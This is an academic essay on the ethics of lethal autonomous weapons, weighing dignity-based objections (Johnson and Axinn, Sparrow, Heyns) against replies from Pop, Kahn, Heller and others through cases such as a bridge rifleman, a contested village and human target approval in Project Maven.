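To win a battle, an army needs to stop enemy soldiers from fighting, and wounding them is usually enough. International law forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding bullets, rests on the principle that disabling men is enough. Wood stresses that these rules govern weapons. A frightened soldier with only seconds to act need not aim for the leg, but engineers must not build a robot that aims for the heart if they could build an equally effective one that aims for the leg. At the bridge,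 Wood's robot would have shot the rifleman in the knee.

Killing is sometimes the only option, but Wood would then have the robot ask a human for permission. Defenders of letting machines decide must therefore show both that killing is necessary and that the machine has to make the decision itself. Because states must also review the legality of new weapons before using them, he puts the burden of proof on the governments that want lethal ones.

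Wood concedes that if lethal robots fought more effectively, the rule against unnecessary harm might not exclude them. His argument also applies better to rifles than to missiles. Simpson and Müller's most plausible targets are tanks and artillery, and a robot cannot easily destroy a tank while sparing its crew. For fast fighting in the air, Wood suggests that operators could give blanket permission to kill in advance. But that would leave the machine to choose whom to kill, which is hard to distinguish from switching on a lethal autonomous weapon.

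Wood favours autonomous weapons that don't aim to kill, and he quotes the engineer John Canning's dream of a machine that takes a soldier's rifle, saws it in half and wishes him a nice day. Wood's argument grows stronger as robots improve, because a precise robot could wound a soldier whom a clumsy one might have to kill. Johnson and Axinn's objection doesn't depend on how well the robot shoots, but Wood doubts that it will persuade people who don't share their intuitions about dignity.

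The possible harm from Johnson and Axinn's ban does change, however. They could put a remote operator in charge of the machine at the checkpoint, and she too could safely wait for the car. The only lives lost because of the ban would then be those that an autonomous robot would have saved and she would not. If there were many, Johnson and Axinn could defend the ban only if saving lives cannot outweigh an affront to dignity.

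## The disputed points: dignity, decision, motive and honour

### Why a robot and not a missile?

If a cruise missile had killed the rifleman at the bridge, few people would say that it had offended his dignity. Pop asks in her ICRC post why a robot should be different. If dignity comes from people's ability to make their own choices, killing a person against his will attacks his dignity, whether the weapon is a robot or an air strike. Pop found no satisfactory explanation in the literature of why a robot would be worse.

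Pop's objection works against anyone who thinks the robot offends dignity by destroying the capacity for choice. But Johnson and Axinn object to how people treat the rifleman when they decide whether he will die. A soldier in battle and a hired murderer both destroy somebody's capacity for choice, but a Kantian judges them differently. Pop also tests a thinner idea than Kant's, since she asks only about self-determined choices, not moral self-government. Her question still needs an answer, because Johnson and Axinn have to explain what an officer who launches a missile does for its victims that the people who send a robot do not.

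One possible answer treats dignity as a rank. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron holds that modern societies try to give every human being the respect they once reserved for the nobility. On this view, the robot insults the rifleman because something of lower rank decides that he will die. The Romans applied a similar idea to executions, throwing low-born convicts to wild animals but usually killing high-ranking ones by the sword.

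Pop objects that a person who died of a virus would then also suffer a violation of dignity, which she finds counter-intuitive. She also suspects that ranking humans above intelligent machines is only a preference for our own species. The virus objection is easier to answer, because nobody sends a virus. A government that set dogs on its prisoners would certainly insult them. To answer the second objection, Johnson and Axinn could rank beings by moral agency, which they deny to machines, rather than by species. Closer To Truth's *Non-conscious on conscious violence* proposes consciousness as the criterion, because a machine might value human life but not in the way that a conscious being can. Either criterion would put today's robots below the rifleman, but a future machine that met it would have to qualify too.

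Pop thinks campaigners cannot easily use the idea of dignity as a rank, because they usually appeal to dignity as a value. Johnson and Axinn may have less trouble than others, because Kant bases people's worth on their moral self-government, which could also set their rank.

Amanda Sharkey accepts that autonomous weapons offend dignity but denies that they are unique in this. An objection to all killing in war as an offence to dignity also applies to a soldier's rifle, and one based on extreme suffering also applies to chemical and nuclear weapons. To single out autonomous weapons, a critic has to hold that whoever decides to kill must understand the value of a life. Sharkey advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone, and she is most convinced by the argument that robots cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. Johnson and Axinn can't rely on that argument, because it would no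 longer hold if robots improved. But Sharkey's point that autonomous weapons are not unique doesn't refute them either, since if chemical weapons also offend dignity, that is a reason to ban both.

Heyns offers the most promising way to distinguish the robot from the missile. He demands that another human being "decide afresh" each time anyone uses force against a person (quoted in Lim 2019, *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*). An officer who fires a missile at a barracks has decided to kill the people inside, even if she doesn't know their names, whereas the people who send out a robot may have decided only what sort of person it will kill.

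### Ten deaths or four

Suppose an army has to take a village. The commander expects ten civilians to die if she sends soldiers and four if she sends robots. About thirty enemy fighters will die either way. She can't put remote operators in charge because the enemy is jamming radio signals. The figures are invented, but the jamming is realistic. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow lists the weakness of communication links as one of the main military reasons for wanting autonomy, along with the speed of modern combat and the cost and boredom of piloting drones.

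If sending robots is only a pro tanto wrong, the commander has to weigh the affront to the people the robots kill against six lives, and most people would probably tell her to send the robots. At the bridge, the same view implies that the robot should not be used, because it saves nobody there and even a slight affront counts against it. One could argue that an army with equally good soldiers available would inflict a needless indignity by using robots, comparable to the needless suffering that the law forbids. A pro tanto wrong therefore supports a rule against using robots without good reason, which is far weaker than the rule Johnson and Axinn want.

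Johnson and Axinn could defend an absolute prohibition by saying that nobody may wrong one person to save others. Many people accept this about torture and would refuse to torture a prisoner even to save six villagers. But the prisoner would otherwise have gone unharmed, whereas soldiers would have lawfully killed the thirty fighters anyway. Johnson and Axinn must explain why the way these fighters die matters more than whether six villagers live.

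Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a position. She believes her only company of soldiers will ignore the difference between combatants and civilians, but she also has robots that observe it accurately. Kahn argues that soldiers who ignore the difference offend the dignity of people who chose not to fight and so left themselves defenceless. Kahn concludes that respect for dignity permits her to send the robots, and may require it if taking the position would also prevent mass assaults on civilians' dignity.

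Kahn then replaces the bad company with a law-abiding one and makes the robots even more accurate. He thinks dignity still requires sending the robots. This is harder to accept, because a careful soldier who mistakes a farmer for a fighter makes a terrible error but shows the farmer no contempt. Kahn's first case is a more serious problem for Johnson and Axinn, who would have to tell the officer to send nobody and accept the military loss.

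Sparrow questions whether machines should be judged by comparison with soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. Soldiers could in principle obey the rules perfectly, so we may demand that they do. Sparrow thinks that someone who sends a machine expecting it to break the rules must believe that only the number of dead matters. That doesn't follow if the deaths the machine causes are accidents of the kind that Simpson and Müller's regulator would tolerate, because the rules of war don't forbid every accidental death.

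The commander might ask the villagers for their consent. Sparrow discusses a claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by their own army, which did more damage. He replies that such consent is close to coerced, since the people asking for it are also threatening to send something worse. In The Strategy Bridge, the retired US Army colonel C. Anthony Pfaff avoids the need for consent by borrowing a principle from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum. If a policy sometimes benefits a person and never harms her, those who follow it can count as acting for her sake. Using robots that lowered every villager's risk would then show respect for the villagers. The totals of ten and four don't establish that every villager's risk would fall, because the robots might endanger some people whom soldiers would have spared. Applbaum's principle also doesn't apply to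 the enemy fighters, whom the robots may be better at killing.

The commander's easiest reply would be to deny that the robots offend anyone's dignity. A condemned man can keep his dignity in front of a firing squad that despises him, so an insult from the killer does not by itself make a death undignified. Whether a killing insults the victim at all depends partly on who the killer is.

### Who does the killing?

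Sparrow bases his account of respect on *War and Massacre* (1972), in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that whatever we do intentionally to another person, even an enemy, must be aimed at him as a subject. A soldier who checks whether a man is a combatant acknowledges that the man might have a right not to be attacked, and so treats him as a person. If a robot does the killing, nobody stands in that relation to the victim, however accurate the robot is.

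But Sparrow grants in *Robots and Respect* that this argument is strongest if the robot itself is the killer. That is an odd thing to say of a machine that isn't a moral agent. It seems at least as natural to say that the commander kills, using the robot. She doesn't know whom it will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. When soldiers lay a mine, there is not yet any fact about who its victim will be. If these people can respect those they kill, perhaps the commander can too. Sparrow's best reply is that the more advocates of such robots praise their ability to make complex decisions alone, the harder it is to believe that the robot merely carries out the commander's intention.

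Sparrow also has a fallback argument, which is that what counts as respect depends partly on convention, as it does in the treatment of corpses. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because of what it expresses. Sparrow thinks most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats him like vermin, and that this shared feeling makes it disrespectful. Kahn illustrates the feeling with a university that sends an autonomous robot into a derelict building to kill disease-carrying rats. Hardly anyone would object, but many would if the robot's targets were people.

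The nine-country survey from 2026 suggests this convention is less settled than Sparrow assumed, since many people who endorsed the principle still found a fully autonomous defence system fairly appropriate. Opinion might soften further as people get used to robots. Sparrow admits that resting the case on convention makes it much weaker than critics would like, though he thinks it is enough to justify a treaty. Johnson and Axinn could not accept convention as the basis, because they think the prohibition holds regardless of what people feel.

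Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves reject both versions in a response that shares Sparrow's title, *Robots and Respect*. They call his distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory", and add that if an army may send soldiers, sending robots that would kill fewer civilians is consistent with what people ordinarily mean by respect. Their reply is strongest against the claim that a commander must know whom she is killing, since much accepted warfare fails that test. It is weaker when applied to weapons that have to interpret what they find after launch, because an accepted weapon such as a missile flying to fixed coordinates does not interpret anything about the people there.

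This dispute raises the question of what "decide" means in Johnson and Axinn's argument. If the robot doesn't really decide, nobody has handed it a decision, because the commander already made the decision herself in general terms. If it does really decide, it begins to look like the kind of agent they say it cannot be. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller made a similar point in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2023, arguing that critics treat the weapon as if it made decisions like a human being, when people determine beforehand which kinds of target it will attack.

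In a symposium on his article, Schwarz and Renic answer that critics need not believe this. They object that a machine takes over a role that until now has depended on human judgement, whether or not it performs the role as a human would. This answer also defends Johnson and Axinn. Their quotation marks around "decide" fit it well, because the robot determines who dies without anyone judging whether that person should.

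On this reading, however, delegation comes in degrees. A commander who releases a robot for ten minutes against a tank column she can see has settled almost everything herself, while one who sends it to hunt fighters across a province for a month has settled very little. In *Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect in Warfare*, published by Ethics & International Affairs, Sparrow remarks that writers disagree about what "choosing the targets" means. Johnson and Axinn need to answer that question because their ban treats the decision to kill as something that people either keep or give away.

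### Reasons and feelings

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make two objections to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules that a machine could follow. The second rests on the fact that someone can do the right thing for a bad reason. They imagine a racist soldier who kills only legitimate targets, but does so out of hatred, and a sociopath who obeys the laws of war, but not for any moral reason. We would be uneasy about sending either of them into combat, even if they made no mistakes. A robot resembles the sociopath, so an army that adopted robots would be sending such fighters as a matter of policy.

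This supports Johnson and Axinn's claim that the process behind a choice matters as well as the answer. But Purves and colleagues treat it as a pro tanto objection, which a large enough moral advantage could outweigh. They also accept the awkward consequence that the objection would apply to a mine that could recognise combatants but not to an ordinary mine, because only the first would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without the right reasons. They would still count the first mine's ability to spare civilians as a moral improvement.

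*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) replies directly that real soldiers will probably act for the right reasons but may not, whereas a robot cannot act for the wrong ones. It concludes that sending the robot is better, and that preferring soldiers for their motives alone makes sense only if the soldiers are ideal. This assumes that a killing done for no reason is morally better than one done from hatred, and by enough to outweigh losing the good reasons behind soldiers' other killings. If nine soldiers in ten shoot for good reasons and the tenth from hatred, replacing them all with robots removes nine good motives along with the bad one, and we can't tell whether that is a gain by counting civilian deaths.

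The commander has motives too. If the robot is only her means, perhaps her reasons are the ones that matter, and they may be excellent. Purves and Jenkins's 2015 argument therefore requires the robot itself to choose, although in 2016 they stressed how much it resembles accepted weapons. The two positions are in tension but compatible, since a weapon could convey its user's respect without having motives.

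Johnson and Axinn use sacrifice to connect motive with feeling. In passages that Lim quotes, they write that values come from sacrifices, and that a robot is aware of following orders but not of sacrificing anything, so it has no values of its own. They grant that a robot will not be "enraged" when its comrades die, which is the advantage Arkin claims for it, but they say it also does not realise how terrible it is to kill the wrong person.

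Lim collects four objections to basing dignity on emotion. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argues that it makes no difference to the victims of a bombing whether their attacker understands the value of life, though Lim is not fully convinced. In the film *The Truman Show*, the producers seem to humiliate a man who doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme, even though he doesn't feel humiliated.

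He puts more weight on the objection that many soldiers lack the required feelings, or have no time for them in battle, so the argument might condemn human combatants as well. Johnson and Axinn could answer that the capacity for feeling is enough. Lim anticipates this reply and says that an unused capacity cannot make a killing respectful. He seems right about the shot at the bridge if the soldier feels nothing when she fires. The capacity might still matter before the shot, because it could have stopped her, but then its value lies in the killings it prevents, which could be counted.

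Emotions also cause wrongful killings. Lim's example is an American helicopter gunner in Iraq who in 2007 mistook a journalist's camera for a gun and killed eleven unarmed people. Lim also argues that machines might come to have emotions. People once knew only the flapping flight of birds, but aeroplanes really fly, and silicon might likewise support real fear or grief. This weakens Johnson and Axinn's "no matter how advanced it appears", but it gives no reason to trust a robot that feels nothing now. It also fits badly with the gunner example, since giving a robot real emotions might bring back the errors that made an unfeeling one attractive.

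One disputed point is whether a machine's moral reasoning could ever be more than imitation. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) agrees with Johnson and Axinn that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents, because their coding restricts them. The phrase "the values of their programmers" fits a machine that learns from examples less well than one that follows handwritten rules, since nobody wrote down the principles it ends up using. But a machine that learned from good soldiers' choices might only be a better mimic. To distinguish moral reasoning from imitation, researchers would have to change the morally relevant facts of a case, see whether the machine's choice changed with them, and trace the reasons inside the machine. Some philosophers would accept a machine that responded reliably to moral reasons as a moral agent even if it was not conscious, though Johnson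 and Axinn would presumably still question whether it had ever sacrificed anything.

### Honour at a distance

Skerker and colleagues ask whether the objections to autonomous weapons differ from those to long-distance weapons that humans guide. An objection based on an honour code that requires physical risk does not, because it also applies to drone operators. But Schwarz and Renic say that hardly any opponent of autonomous weapons thinks killing is legitimate only if the killer is in physical danger.

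That leaves judgement and the ability to refuse. Heller doubts that soldiers exercise much judgement either. He cites reconnaissance by fire, in which soldiers shoot at a place where the enemy may be hiding without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic reply that a soldier who doesn't know whom she is shooting at still understands what it means to kill a human being and can take responsibility for it. A missile officer or drone operator could pass this test from any distance, but a robot could not. Basing honour on this understanding suits Johnson and Axinn's purposes better than basing it on danger, although honour then depends on the same understanding that their other arguments already require.

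More broadly, Heller argues that in complying with the laws of war "humans are the problem, not the solution", and he lists biases that distort their judgement, from overconfidence to stereotyping. He also thinks the worst fault of duty-based objections is that they would forbid autonomous weapons even where these would save civilians, as in the village. Schwarz and Renic answer that he is comparing real soldiers with imaginary machines. Part of Heller's evidence on recognising guns is a promotional video in which a company claims nearly 95% certainty for a scanner meant for places such as shopping malls.

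Simple arithmetic supports their caution. Suppose ten people in a crowd of 1,000 had guns, and a scanner correctly classified 95% of armed people and 95% of unarmed people. It would identify nine or ten of the armed people, but it would also wrongly flag about fifty unarmed people. Better machines would make fewer of these mistakes, and Schwarz and Renic expect more data and better hardware to solve some of the problems. They think others may remain, and they call the belief that machines will one day behave better than soldiers an article of faith. Heller needs evidence from real fighting to show that this belief is more than faith.

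However, keeping a person in charge does not guarantee that the person exercises judgement. Schwarz and Renic describe Project Maven, an American programme whose software proposes targets for a human to approve. They cite a report that operators can approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Heller could say that a human who approves targets at this rate adds little worth protecting. Schwarz and Renic see the rate as a sign of what such systems do to the people who work with them. The operator can still refuse a target, so she may satisfy a code of honour that requires only the ability to refuse. But if 45 seconds is too short to judge whether a particular person may be killed, Johnson and Axinn's argument from dignity also counts against killings that a human has formally approved.
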